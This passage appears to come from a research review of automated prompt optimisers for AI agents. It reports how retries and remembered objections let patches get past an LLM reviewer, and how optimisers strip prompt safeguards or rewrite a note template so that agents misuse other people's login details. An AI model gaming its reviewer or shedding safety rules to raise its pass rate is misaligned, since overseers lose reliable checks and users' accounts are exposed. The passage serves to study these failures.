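All these checks depend on a reliable measure of success, which some tasks lack. On PROCTOR's free-form contract tasks, an LLM judge decides which cases pass, so the retest repeats that judge's errors. CARE can use customer ratings, but most customers leave none, and a late courier can lower a rating regardless of what the agent says.

Retries make the reviewer more likely to approve a bad patch. If it wrongly approved bad patches 20% of the time, at least one of three independent bad patches would pass 49% of the time. PROCTOR's optimiser also keeps the reviewer's objections in memory between attempts, so a patch that passes on the third try may be better than the first draft or may only be closer to what this reviewer accepts. Wahi acknowledges the problem and limits the number of attempts, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

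Fixed rules catch only the problems their authors anticipated. For example, PROCTOR's scan for patches that tell a module to open files looks for known phrases, so it can miss a new wording. A retest can also miss the loss of a safeguard if another one still prevents the harm. If the reader must quote its source and the checker must compare the reply with the passages, removing either rule might leave the pass rate unchanged while making the next failure more likely to reach an employee.

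So and colleagues tested this with an agent whose prompt contained four safeguards against using another person's login details. Two of the four were each enough on their own. In one run, a test that checked every batch for harm accepted three deletions in a row. The final version was still safe with the original model, but with a weaker model the agent misused login details in 57.5% of runs.

Larger tests can make a system more likely to lose a safeguard that lowers its pass rate. In a second simulation, one safeguard reduced task success by 15 points. Tests on 20 cases were too weak to detect the benefit of deleting it, and all six systems stayed protected. When the tests used 40 cases, they detected the benefit, and all six systems lost their protection.

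Developers can place safety rules where the optimiser can't edit them, but they have to know which text matters. So and colleagues also ran GEPA three times on the login task. It left every rule about login details intact, but twice it turned a template for notes into an instruction to log in with whatever details the note contained. The original model still obeyed the rules. With the weaker model, those two versions misused login details in 2 of 40 runs and 5 of 40, while the starting version did so in none of 80.
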